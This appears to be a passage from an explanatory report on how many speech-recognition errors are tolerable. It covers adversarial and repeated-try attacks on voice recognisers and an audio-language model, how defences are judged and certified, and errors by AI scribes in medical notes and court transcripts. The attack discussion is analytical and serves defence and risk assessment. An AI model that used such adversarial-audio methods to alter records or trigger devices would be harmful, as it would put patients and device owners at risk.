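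These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

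Technical standards could make "appropriate" more precise. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A draft on cybersecurity had been open for public comment in May, but the final version was still in preparation.

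## What changes in the assessment when an attacker chooses the input?

If P(x) is the probability that recording x turns up in ordinary use, and err(x) is 1 when the recogniser gets it wrong and 0 when it doesn't, the error rate that a test estimates is

p = Σ_x P(x) · err(x)

The thresholds and sample sizes in the previous section assume that recordings are drawn from P. An attacker can instead choose to submit only recordings for which err(x) is 1. How often harm occurs then depends on how hard such recordings are to find, which the test did not measure.

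### Repeated tries

An attacker with no technical skill can simply submit ordinary recordings until one causes the error. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the recogniser on a voice-operated door mistakes one unrelated phrase in 10,000 for "open the door".

| Tries | Chance that the door opens at least once |
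|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The last row applies the 3/n rule in reverse. If a tester would need n error-free trials to rule out this error rate, an attacker who makes n tries will almost certainly get in.

At two and a half seconds per phrase, 10,000 tries take about seven hours, and anyone at home could hear them. If the door locks after five failures, the chance of success falls to 0.05 per cent. The American standards body NIST limits failed biometric logins for the same reason, as the section on voice authentication describes. But a limit on tries doesn't help if the attacker can run the same recogniser on their own computer and test as many phrases as they like.

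An attacker can also succeed more often than the average error rate suggests. Suppose all the door's errors occur in 1 per cent of conditions, such as one accent heard over heavy background noise, and the error rate there is one in 100. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but an attacker who knows to use those conditions has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 tries.

### One recording, many victims

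A chance error affects only the user it happens to, but an attacker can reuse a recording that works. Suppose 10,000 households own the same voice-controlled door. If each door picks up one unrelated phrase, about one will open by mistake. An attacker who finds a recording that opens one door can play it at all of them. Protopopov's best recording produced the chosen sentence in four of ten plays. At that rate, playing the recording once at each door would open about 4,000 of them.

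The search also takes less computing time per victim when the same recording is used on many doors. Protopopov's search took 11.5 hours of computing, or about four seconds per door for 10,000 doors, and people who copy the file don't have to search at all. His test used one loudspeaker and one laptop, so the recording might work much less well elsewhere, but even a success rate of 1 per cent would open 100 of the 10,000 doors.

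How far an attack spreads depends on what the targets have in common. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, explains this for secure chips. Smart cards often share a secret key, so an attacker who extracts it from one card can defeat a whole class of them. Many newer devices each have their own key, so extracting one key affects only that device unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack. Copies of a public speech model resemble the smart cards in that they all have the same parameters.

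Reuse also has a drawback for the attacker, because an operator who knows the recording can block the file or train the recogniser to handle it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a defender has a significant advantage when the attacker has to move first. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker can build a new recording for each new version of the model.

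### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues criticised research on defences, mostly for image classifiers. They found well over fifty papers that used much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random input that the model handles correctly and may change it only slightly. The defence succeeds if the model's answer stays the same.

The simplest way to get around such a defence is what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get the input wrong anyway. Every defence they surveyed is open to this attack because each makes some errors on its test set. Many defences make the attack easier by adding errors on unmodified inputs. For example, an attacker who submits clean recordings would get more errors from a recogniser defended with TransferBreaker than from an undefended one.

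Gilmer and colleagues also argue that attackers rarely need a small perturbation. They sort attackers by what each is free to submit:

- a change that nobody can distinguish from the original
- any change that preserves the content, as when pirates crop a film to get it past a copyright filter
- any input that seems innocent to a listener or viewer
- any input that carries a required payload, such as an advertisement in spam
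- anything at all

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real product that someone would attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Someone attacking a voice assistant needs a recording that sounds innocent only if a person is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. If nobody is home, the attacker can play an ordinary recording of the command.

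The case for hidden changes is somewhat stronger in speech recognition. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the user submits a recording that someone else has tampered with, and the attack fails if the user becomes suspicious. But the user doesn't have the original for comparison, so the recording only has to sound innocent, which is easier to achieve than making it indistinguishable from the original.

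Software may easily detect a perturbation that people can't hear. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, criticise audio research for treating inaudible perturbations as undetectable and for assuming that defenders can only listen.

### Errors that are rare but easy to find

An attacker can find errors even when they are extremely rare. Gilmer and colleagues cite their earlier work on an artificial data set with many dimensions, where an attacker could reliably find errors although the model's test error was below 10^-8. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300 million clean trials to show that a recogniser's error rate was that low.

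A simplified calculation shows how errors can be rare even when a typical recording is close to one. Suppose the recordings are pure random noise, each with 40,000 samples of standard deviation σ. A model gets one in 100 million of them wrong, all on the far side of a flat boundary. A normally distributed quantity exceeds 5.6 standard deviations about once in 100 million draws, so the boundary lies 5.6σ from the centre. A typical recording has a total size of √40,000 × σ, or 200σ. A change of 5.6σ straight towards the boundary, about 1/36 of the recording's size, is therefore enough to cause an error. A random change of the same size typically moves the recording only 0.03σ towards the boundary.

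The calculation shows only that a model can have a tiny error rate and still have errors near almost every input. It may not carry over to speech recognition, because speech isn't random noise and real models don't have flat boundaries. Gilmer and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the tight relationship in their artificial data holds for images.

Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his four co-authors about what to conclude from test error and set out his view in a separate subsection of the paper. Gilmer and the others argue that a model with more errors should, if anything, be easier to attack, so a defence that adds errors makes a system less secure unless its developers can justify the trade-off. Goodfellow replies that for security the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. His example is an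 attack that takes a single gradient step from each input. The altered inputs are such a tiny fraction of all possible inputs that random testing would never find one, but an attacker can produce them at will. A defence that removes these errors could therefore be worthwhile even if it adds a few ordinary ones.

The speech experiments support Goodfellow on this point. In the codec tests by Prescott and colleagues, a team that tried only random noise on the undefended Whisper would have thought the model was safe. But his argument doesn't answer the objection that attackers may not use small perturbations at all. A defence can remove every error of the kind he describes and still fail to stop an attacker who plays a recording.

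### The share of attacks at which a defence pays

Goodfellow suggests choosing a model for the conditions in which it will be used, including how often someone will attack it. Assuming no attacks is usually too optimistic, and assuming that every input is an attack is too pessimistic.

Let q be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. A defence adds Δe to the error rate on ordinary inputs and takes Δa off the error rate under attack. It reduces the total number of errors when

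(1 − q) · Δe < q · Δa

which rearranges to

q > q* = Δe / (Δe + Δa)

If a defence adds 2 percentage points of error on ordinary inputs and removes 50 points on attacked ones, the break-even share of attacked inputs, q*, is 2/52, or 3.8 per cent. Below that share, the defence causes more errors than it prevents.

The results of Nafez and colleagues give the following break-even shares, with changes in percentage points of word error rate:

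| Defence | Added on clean speech | Removed under attack | Break-even share q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransferBreaker, average of four models | 2.5 | 64.8 | 3.7% |
| Noise removal, Whisper-medium | 1.3 | 22.5 | 5.5% |
| Standard adversarial training, average of four models | 3.9 | 49.8 | 7.3% |
| Diffusion purification, Whisper-medium | 13.5 | 34.9 | 28% |

These attackers had access only to the public model. For Whisper-medium, TransferBreaker's break-even share rises from 3.7 to 5.9 per cent if the attacker also knows the defence method and has the private training data. On speech with phone compression, TransferBreaker also lowered the ordinary error rate, so it is worth having even if nobody attacks.

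Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar result, for images, from a 2018 paper by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. The defence was better than no defence only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs were attacks. That figure assumes one attack method with ten gradient steps. If a stronger attack got past the defence more often, the defence's benefit on attacked inputs (Δa) would shrink and the break-even share of attacks would rise.

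For this reason, published values of Δa are often too high. Gilmer and colleagues report that later researchers found 18 defences to be weaker than their developers had reported. One warning sign is that a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker, who could always copy the weaker one. This happened in the first adaptive test of the Mimi codec.

So far the rule has treated all errors as equally bad. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

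q* = Δe / (Δe + k · Δa)

With the same 2 and 50 points, the defence is worthwhile once about one input in 2,500 is an attack if k = 100, or one in 25,000 if k = 1,000. A high k makes sense for a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses the dose or the command where an error does most damage. But the values of Δa in the table come from untargeted attacks, so an operator can't use them to work out how much a defence reduces the risk of an altered dose.

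### When the attacker reacts

A deeper flaw in the rule is that q, the share of inputs that are attacks, depends on the defence. Suppose an undefended recogniser has an error rate of 5 per cent on ordinary inputs and 90 per cent under attack, while a defended one has rates of 7 and 40 per cent. Without the defence, q is 5 per cent and the overall error rate is 9.25 per cent. With it, most attackers give up, q falls to 1 per cent and the overall rate is 7.33 per cent. An operator who now applies the rule removes the defence, because q is below 3.8 per cent. The overall rate would fall to 5.85 per cent if q stayed at 1 per cent, but the attackers return and the rate goes back to 9.25 per cent.

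Risk analysts had the same problem with terrorism. A common formula calculates risk as the product of three numbers:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm it would do. *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a page by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a risk analysis method of this kind for infrastructure owners.

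Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, points out that the formula's three numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the resulting risks don't add up properly, and that the scores don't show how best to divide a budget. The formula also ignores correlations among its components. For example, suppose attacks on a recogniser succeed 80 per cent of the time on half of all days and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. Attackers know which days are easier, and they strike on 20 per cent of those days and never on the others. Average threat is 10 per cent and average vulnerability is 45 per cent, so the formula gives a 4.5 per cent chance of a successful attack per day, when the true chance is 8 per cent.

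Cox mainly objects to assigning a probability to what an intelligent opponent will do instead of modelling how the opponent pursues a goal. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples. If attackers read the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoid those at the top, the ranking becomes wrong. If they are unsure what will work and pick whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will turn out to be right.

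Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Suppose an attacker has two plans, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with a 60 per cent chance, and a successful attack by either kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can protect strongly against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or moderately against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, dividing the defence saves 576,000 lives on average, while defending only against B saves 540,000, even though B is more likely to succeed.

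An attacker who can download a speech model can rehearse on a private copy and use only the recordings that worked. The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, then depends mostly on how long the attacker is willing to rehearse. Brown and Cox make the same point about attackers' patience. The formula's vulnerability term therefore depends on the attacker as well as the defended system.

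Data on past attacks can also mislead. In an invented data set from the same paper, 46 per cent of type A attacks succeeded and only 11 per cent of type B. But skilled attackers had nearly always chosen A, while unskilled ones had more often chosen B, and each group was about twice as successful with B. A defender who relied on the totals would strengthen defences against A and push attackers towards B, which works better.

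Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who defend the formula because they regard expected harm as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Invented examples show that the formula can fail badly even when each of its numbers is a fair average, though they can't show how often it fails in practice. An operator therefore has no good reason to rely on it when attackers can observe the system and adapt.

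### Choosing a defence as a move in a game

Cox proposes modelling the decision in two levels. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence with the least harmful response. If the attacker simply wants to do as much harm as possible, the defender solves

minimise over d the maximum over a of H(d, a)

where d is a defence, a is an attack and H is the expected harm. An invented example for the voice-operated door shows how the answer can change. At present, 90 per cent of attacks hide a command in music and 10 per cent simply play a recording of someone saying "open the door".

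| Defence | Hidden commands that succeed | Plain recordings that succeed | Success rate with today's attacks | Success rate after attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| Adversarial training | 10% | 40% | 13% | 40% |
| Confirmation on the owner's phone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Adversarial training is the best choice if we consider only today's attacks, but attackers will switch to plain recordings once it is in place, and confirmation by phone is then twice as good. Gilmer and colleagues similarly say that the best protection may lie outside the classifier, for example in a device that notifies its user of every command.

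The method is only as good as its list of attacks and its estimates of what attackers want. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, try to keep threat estimates but let attackers' preferences shift when the defender invests in security, which still requires the analyst to see the choice from the attacker's side. Brown and Cox suggest that a defender who can't predict the attacker should list the probabilities consistent with what is known and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. This avoids false precision, but if the list is too broad, it can lead to heavy spending on an attack that nobody would bother to make.

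### Rating the effort instead of the probability

Security certification mostly rates an attack by how much effort it would take rather than how likely it is. The evaluation method of the Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying computer products, adds up points for five factors. The table gives the points as O'Donoghue summarises them, except for the zero for time, which comes from the method itself. It applies the factors to an attacker who uses a published tool to make an adversarial sound file against a public speech model.

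| Factor | Points | Attack on a downloaded speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0–19 | Perhaps less than a day |
| General expertise | 0–8 | Some |
| Knowledge of the target | 0–11 | Public |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | Unlimited while searching |
| Equipment | 0–9 | Standard, under €10,000 |

Such an attack could score zero on every factor except expertise, which adds at most 8 of the possible 57 points. *Decoding Deception* (2025) reports making effective adversarial recordings for an open-source recogniser within a minute each, with perturbations 35 dB quieter than the speech. The rating also covers the time needed to develop the method, but Common Criteria notes that freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks that others designed. An attack on a private model through a loudspeaker would score higher, because the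 attacker must discover how the target behaves and get close to its microphone.

The total places the required attacker on a scale of Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. A certificate means the product resisted attackers up to a certain level in the evaluator's tests. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, similarly rates an attack's feasibility as high, medium, low or very low according to the effort needed, and manufacturers may calculate that effort from the same kinds of factors.

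Common Criteria takes an attacker's motivation into account but doesn't convert it into a probability of attack, because motivation is a useful predictor only at the extremes. A highly motivated attacker will probably attack and an indifferent one won't, but there is no reliable conversion for the levels in between. The method's point values also have no mathematical proof, and evaluators may adjust them for a particular technology.

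For speech systems, the larger weakness of an effort rating for a single target is that it ignores reuse of the same recording. Common Criteria gives one total for finding an attack and carrying it out. The version for smart cards rates the two stages separately, although O'Donoghue criticises people for applying it to products it was never meant for. The separation matters when a search takes hours and playback takes seconds. Suppose an attacker spends £5,000 to find a recording and £1 to play it to each target, and that it works 40 per cent of the time and earns £10 when it does. Each play brings in £4 on average, or £3 after the cost of playing it. Attacking one target would lose money, but the recording makes a profit once the attacker can reach about 1,700. The operator should therefore also estimate how many targets one recording could reach.

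### Attacks outside the laboratory

The clearest cases outside research used simple methods. Gillin (2018) cites broadcast stunts by Burger King and the cartoon *South Park* that set off voice assistants in viewers' homes. Both used ordinary audible speech, which required no gradient-based optimization. They fit the prediction by Gilmer and colleagues that people who want to misuse a system will choose the easiest method.

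The hidden perturbations described in earlier sections all come from experiments, and Xie and colleagues state that they attacked no deployed system. The phrase "real world" in a title may mean only that the sound was played through a loudspeaker. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), the researchers played noise from a laptop alongside four-second clips of speech and gave the recording to the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio. Its output was much worse than with random noise of similar strength. This is evidence that the attack works through the air, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it outside an experiment.

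None of this establishes that criminals have never used a hidden perturbation. Finding out would take a systematic check of incident databases, court cases and news reports, and even an empty result would be hard to interpret. Suppose there have been n attacks, and each has a probability r of being noticed, recognised as an attack and reported. The chance that no report exists is (1 − r)^n. By the same reasoning as in the 3/n rule, a complete absence of reports is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to about

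n ≈ 3/r

attacks. If one attack in 100 leads to a report, there could have been 300 without any public trace.

For hidden changes to speech, r is probably low, because a transcript with "fifty" in place of "fifteen" looks like an ordinary recognition error and the recording needed to prove otherwise may no longer exist. Xie and colleagues note that people who rely on audio rather than text may be less able to check a recogniser's output or notice interference. For a loud attack on thousands of homes, r is close to 1, so an absence of reports would be good evidence that such attacks are rare.

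Xie and colleagues also argue that an absence of published attacks implies only that the weaknesses are poorly understood. That goes too far, since attackers may know about a weakness and ignore it because stealing a password or making a convincing phone call is easier. In that case attacks really are rare, but they could quickly become more common if the easier methods stopped working or a successful attack became worth more.

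An operator can get better evidence about its own system by keeping the audio for a random sample of transcripts and having someone investigate the serious errors. If that raised r from 1 to 20 per cent, an operator that found no attacks could conclude that there had probably been at most about 15, instead of 300.

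## Which errors are tolerated in medical notes and court records?

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record. Health services tolerate some errors in these notes, and the number depends mostly on how they choose the software and who checks the notes.

### How Ontario approved its scribes

Since April 2025, doctors in Ontario have been able to buy AI scribes from a list of vendors approved by Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how 20 vendors got onto the list. They first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points, and any vendor with at least 371 could pass. The table shows some of the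 criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 45 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| All criteria, including others not shown | 530 | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score at this stage, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The average approved vendor received 12 points for accuracy and 136 for presence in Ontario. It would still have passed with 393 points if it had received none for accuracy, but would have failed with 269 if it had received none for presence in Ontario.

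To score accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the speakers had said. All 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

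Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate. Every product worked from the same recordings, so one difficult drug name could explain many of the 12 wrong drugs. By the exact version of the 3/n rule, a product that got the drugs right in both consultations could still make an error in up to 78 per cent of consultations, at 95 per cent confidence. The audit also doesn't separate mistakes in recognising speech from mistakes in summarising it. The test does show that serious errors were easy to find, and Supply Ontario approved the products anyway.

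Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It argued that the weights were appropriate when combined with the mandatory requirements of the first stage. But vendors themselves declared that they met those requirements, which doesn't measure accuracy. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future, which, unlike heavier weights, can rule out an inaccurate product. It cited security and privacy as the reason for the minimums, so it is less clear how strict the accuracy minimum will be.

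The auditor says these errors could harm patients but doesn't link any injury to them. The test used simulated consultations, so it could not have hurt anyone. It doesn't show whether similar errors have harmed patients in ordinary use, where a wrong drug in a note might look like the doctor's own mistake.

### Measuring harm instead of words

A better test would use more recordings and count the errors that could harm someone. Word error rate (WER) is a poor substitute for such a count. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, compared it with doctors' judgements of what patients had said. The doctors judged 298 utterances, and the comparison left out 20 that contained no errors apart from fillers such as "um". About two fifths of the utterances came from real telephone calls in which an automated agent questioned patients after cataract surgery, and the rest came from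 mock consultations with a general practitioner. One commercial recogniser transcribed the calls and another transcribed the consultations.

Two ophthalmologists compared the correct and automatic versions of each utterance and judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They agreed on 79 per cent of the utterances and settled the rest by discussion. The rank correlation between WER and their final labels was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Even the best of the 28 automatic measures, which uses a language model to check whether two sentences imply each other, reached only 0.42.

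In one example, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing up. The patient's answer began "Not throat", but the recogniser wrote "not so". WER was only 12 per cent, but the clinicians judged the impact significant, because a reader can't tell whether "not so" refers to the throat or to something else, such as breathing. Another patient, asked about nausea, said they had "been feeling fine actually". The recogniser wrote "it's sitting fine actually", which changed nothing important despite a WER of 33 per cent.

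The correlation might be higher for whole systems than for single sentences. The utterances averaged 11 words, so one wrong word changed WER a lot. Ellis and colleagues also left out utterances without errors and deliberately added some with many errors. Their result shows that WER can't pick out the dangerous sentences in a transcript. They didn't run competing recognisers on the same recordings, so they couldn't test whether a recogniser with half the WER makes half as many dangerous errors.

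The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the errors. Its judgements matched the final labels in 90 per cent of 50 test cases, compared with 94 and 80 per cent for the two clinicians' individual labels. This could make larger tests affordable. However, 50 cases is a small sample, and both lead authors work for Ufonia, the company that runs the cataract calls. The model needs a correct transcript for comparison, so it can't warn a doctor about errors during a real consultation.

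Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, traced errors from the audio into the finished medical note. They used 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of speech. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each one, and a language model turned the transcript into a structured note with a triage level (how urgently the patient needs care). They then added noise to the same recordings and reran the software with the same settings, so any change in the notes came from the noise. Physicians had checked a list of the facts each note should contain.

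Two of their measures count new errors, meaning errors that were absent when the recording had no added noise:

- Under-triage is the share of consultations in which the software newly rates the patient as less urgent than the reference does.
- The safety-critical error rate is the share in which the note newly contains a serious warning sign, or another safety-critical item, that the reference doesn't contain.

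Another language model, GPT-5.2, also rated each note from 1 to 5, and notes that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsafe. The table shows the results with other people talking in the background.

| Measure | No added noise | Speech 15 dB above background voices | Speech 10 dB above background voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with a wrong negation in the transcript | 19.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| New under-triage | – | 2.2% | 3.3% |
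| New safety-critical errors | – | 75.4% | 83.5% |
| Notes rated unsafe | 13.6% | 66.9% | 78.7% |

Under-triage stayed rare while invented warnings became common, probably because an invented symptom usually makes a patient seem more urgent. In one example, the patient complained of an aching ankle, and the noisy transcript added a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. With the quieter background voices, the triage level was the same as without noise in 92 per cent of consultations, although two thirds of the notes were unsafe. A hospital that checked only the triage levels would have missed most of the unsafe notes. The safety-critical error rate, by contrast, counts invented warnings but ignores omitted ones.

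Steady noise, such as office or traffic noise, did less damage but was harder to notice. It raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. In a 1,700-word consultation, that rise in WER means about 12 more word errors, and one of them can be a missing "don't". The exact shares depend on GPT-5.2's judgement and on one combination of recogniser and language model. The comparison between clean and noisy versions is more reliable because the same judge scored both.

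Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe notes by requiring the software to support each important claim with an exact quotation from the transcript, and deleting claims without one. This removes claims the language model invents, but makes the notes less complete. It can't correct the recogniser's errors. If the patient said "two hours" and the recogniser transcribed it as "two days", the software will find a quotation that supports the wrong duration.

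### How Britain classifies scribes

English patients have reported the same kinds of error from real consultations. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises an August 2026 warning, reported by the Guardian, from Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients. One AI scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which means no damage to the covering of the nerves, and the patient was told of a condition that the test had ruled out. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

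These cases show that such errors reach patients, but not how often. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) drew on 44 stories from people who chose to respond, one of whom said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. It concludes that nobody yet knows whether scribes cause more or fewer errors than clinicians' own notes.

Accounts of how Britain regulates these tools differ partly because some were written before the official position became clearer. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England, which runs England's health service, told hospitals and doctors in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Class I is the lowest class, and only higher classes need outside certification. The Auditor General presented this instruction as an example for Ontario. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, which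 regulates medicines and medical devices, published guidance under which many scribes aren't medical devices.

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) classifies scribes by what the manufacturer intends them to do. A scribe is not a medical device if a clinician reviews its output and it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters, or suggests codes for conditions the speakers named. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without a clinician's approval. Stanciuc's article says that none of the 27 scribes in use in England is regulated as a device, but the guidance contains no blanket exemption, and each product's status depends on its functions and marketing.

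This classification depends on the use that the maker claims for a product, not on how often the product makes errors. A scribe that got every drug wrong would not be a device if its maker sold it only for writing notes, but it would become one if the maker advertised that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products could face different rules because of their marketing, and that a summary which informs treatment supports decisions however it is labelled. The MHRA partly anticipates this by rejecting a disclaimer if the maker implies a medical use elsewhere. It also expects makers to reduce the risk of invented text through design before relying on warnings, but the rules for devices don't apply to a product that stays within the exempt uses.

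The people who buy and use those products are responsible for them. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital managers signed jointly with the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving the text before anyone relies on it. NHS England also keeps a list of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete. Ontario's list is similar in that respect.

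### How many errors does a reviewer catch?

Review makes errors tolerable only if reviewers catch enough of them. Suppose 4 per cent of draft notes contain a serious error, and a GP who sees 25 patients a day catches three quarters of these errors. One note in 100 then enters the record with a serious error, or about one every four working days. If the GP catches only half, it is one every two days.

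Doctors have an advantage over most proofreaders because they took part in the conversation. But they check the note from memory, which makes some errors hard to catch. They may spot an unexpected drug more easily than a missing remark about the patient's mood, because nothing on the page points to the omission. Omissions of that kind were the most common fault in Ontario's test. The letter to hospital managers also lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a risk to consider.

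*Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Forty-five users (32 per cent) reported errors often or always, and 20 of them said that the errors had significant or critical implications. Even so, 78 users rated the notes better than standard ones. GPs could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey doesn't measure what share they missed. A GP who reported few errors may have a good scribe or may check carelessly.

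Healthwatch England, by contrast, reports several accounts of patients who found errors that a professional had missed. One patient, a health professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in their own summary, got it corrected and called the experience very traumatising. Review therefore fails at least sometimes, and a patient without medical training might not have recognised the mistake. Neither source gives the proportion of errors that reviewers catch, and the argument for human review depends on that figure.

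OntarioMD, a body that supports doctors' use of technology, issued guidelines telling doctors to check the notes, but Supply Ontario didn't require the software to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has since said that it will work with vendors to see whether a mandatory confirmation is feasible. Doctors also had some reason to trust the products. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, by two family doctors who use scribes, says physicians were assured that approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions.

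A sign-off would record who accepted the note, but a busy doctor can click a button without reading it. Requiring one could even leave the doctor worse off, since they would be blamed for errors that are hard to see. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a similar complaint that the British guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

A hospital could measure the catch rate directly by keeping the scribe's first draft, the doctor's final version and the recording for a random sample of consultations. If an auditor who listened to the recordings found 50 serious errors in the drafts, and the doctors had corrected 35 of them, the catch rate would be about 70 per cent. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* already calls for regular audits of notes and for monitoring independent of the manufacturer. Auditing only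 the final notes would show how many errors remain, but not whether the scribe or the reviewer needs to improve.

### Court transcripts

Courts have long had the kind of sign-off that Ontario lacked. In Indiana, a court reporter must certify that a trial transcript is correct. In July 2026, the state's Court of Appeals decided *Williams v. State* using a transcript it called "far from the best". The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the relevant part of the opinion in *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript*.

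The court found numerous typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections, and wrong names for witnesses and lawyers. The transcript also attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court, and an objection, presumably by the defendant Williams, to the bailiff. Ordinary WER would not include these misattributions, since every word could be correct. Yet an appeal can depend on whether the defence objected at the trial, so naming the wrong speaker can be a critical error.

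The judges said that the errors "complicated but did not substantially impede" their review. They reminded the reporter of the duty to be accurate and decided the appeal. They could tolerate these errors partly because they could work out what the record should have said. A prosecution's closing argument is recognisable even if the transcript names the wrong speaker, and the lawyers on both sides have reason to look for mistakes that hurt their clients. An appeal also allows more time for checking than a prescription filled the same afternoon.

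Judges who read only the transcript can notice only errors that look wrong, so they may accept a transcript without noticing serious errors. If a witness said "I didn't see him" and the transcript reads "I did see him", the rest of the text may not reveal the change. The court's conclusion therefore covers only the errors it found in one case and doesn't show that transcripts of this quality are good enough.

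The case is also weak evidence about speech recognition. The judges inferred from the types of error that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript, but they named no software in the quoted passage. A careless person could have made some of the same mistakes. The court pointed to similar errors in the transcript of another Indiana case, *Orr v. State*, in March 2026, so the problem may not be isolated.

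### Who could gain from altering a record?

None of the errors described so far appears deliberate, but some people would benefit from a false record. A patient might want a note of severe pain to support an insurance claim or a request for a restricted drug. A doctor facing a complaint might want the note to include a warning that the patient never received. A clinic might earn more if the note listed extra conditions. In court, either side could gain from a changed answer or a missing objection.

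Most of these people don't need an adversarial recording. The patient can exaggerate aloud, and the doctor can edit the note. Hidden sound would be more useful to someone who can't do either, such as a relative in the room who wants a particular statement in the record. But the background voices in the tests by Jiang and colleagues suggest that the relative could simply speak aloud, since someone else's speech can end up in the note as if the patient had said it. A courtroom offers less opportunity, because many people hear the testimony and the opposing side can dispute the transcript.

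A vendor that wants approval also has a motive to cheat. Ontario's vendors produced their test notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario warned that vendors could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes, though the audit doesn't accuse any vendor of doing so. Healthy Debate reports that journalists caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who don't exist. Supply Ontario says it will consider live demonstrations in future purchases, which would make it harder to rerun recordings or alter notes and wouldn't require any defence against adversarial sound.

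## Which errors are tolerated in air traffic control and emergency calls?

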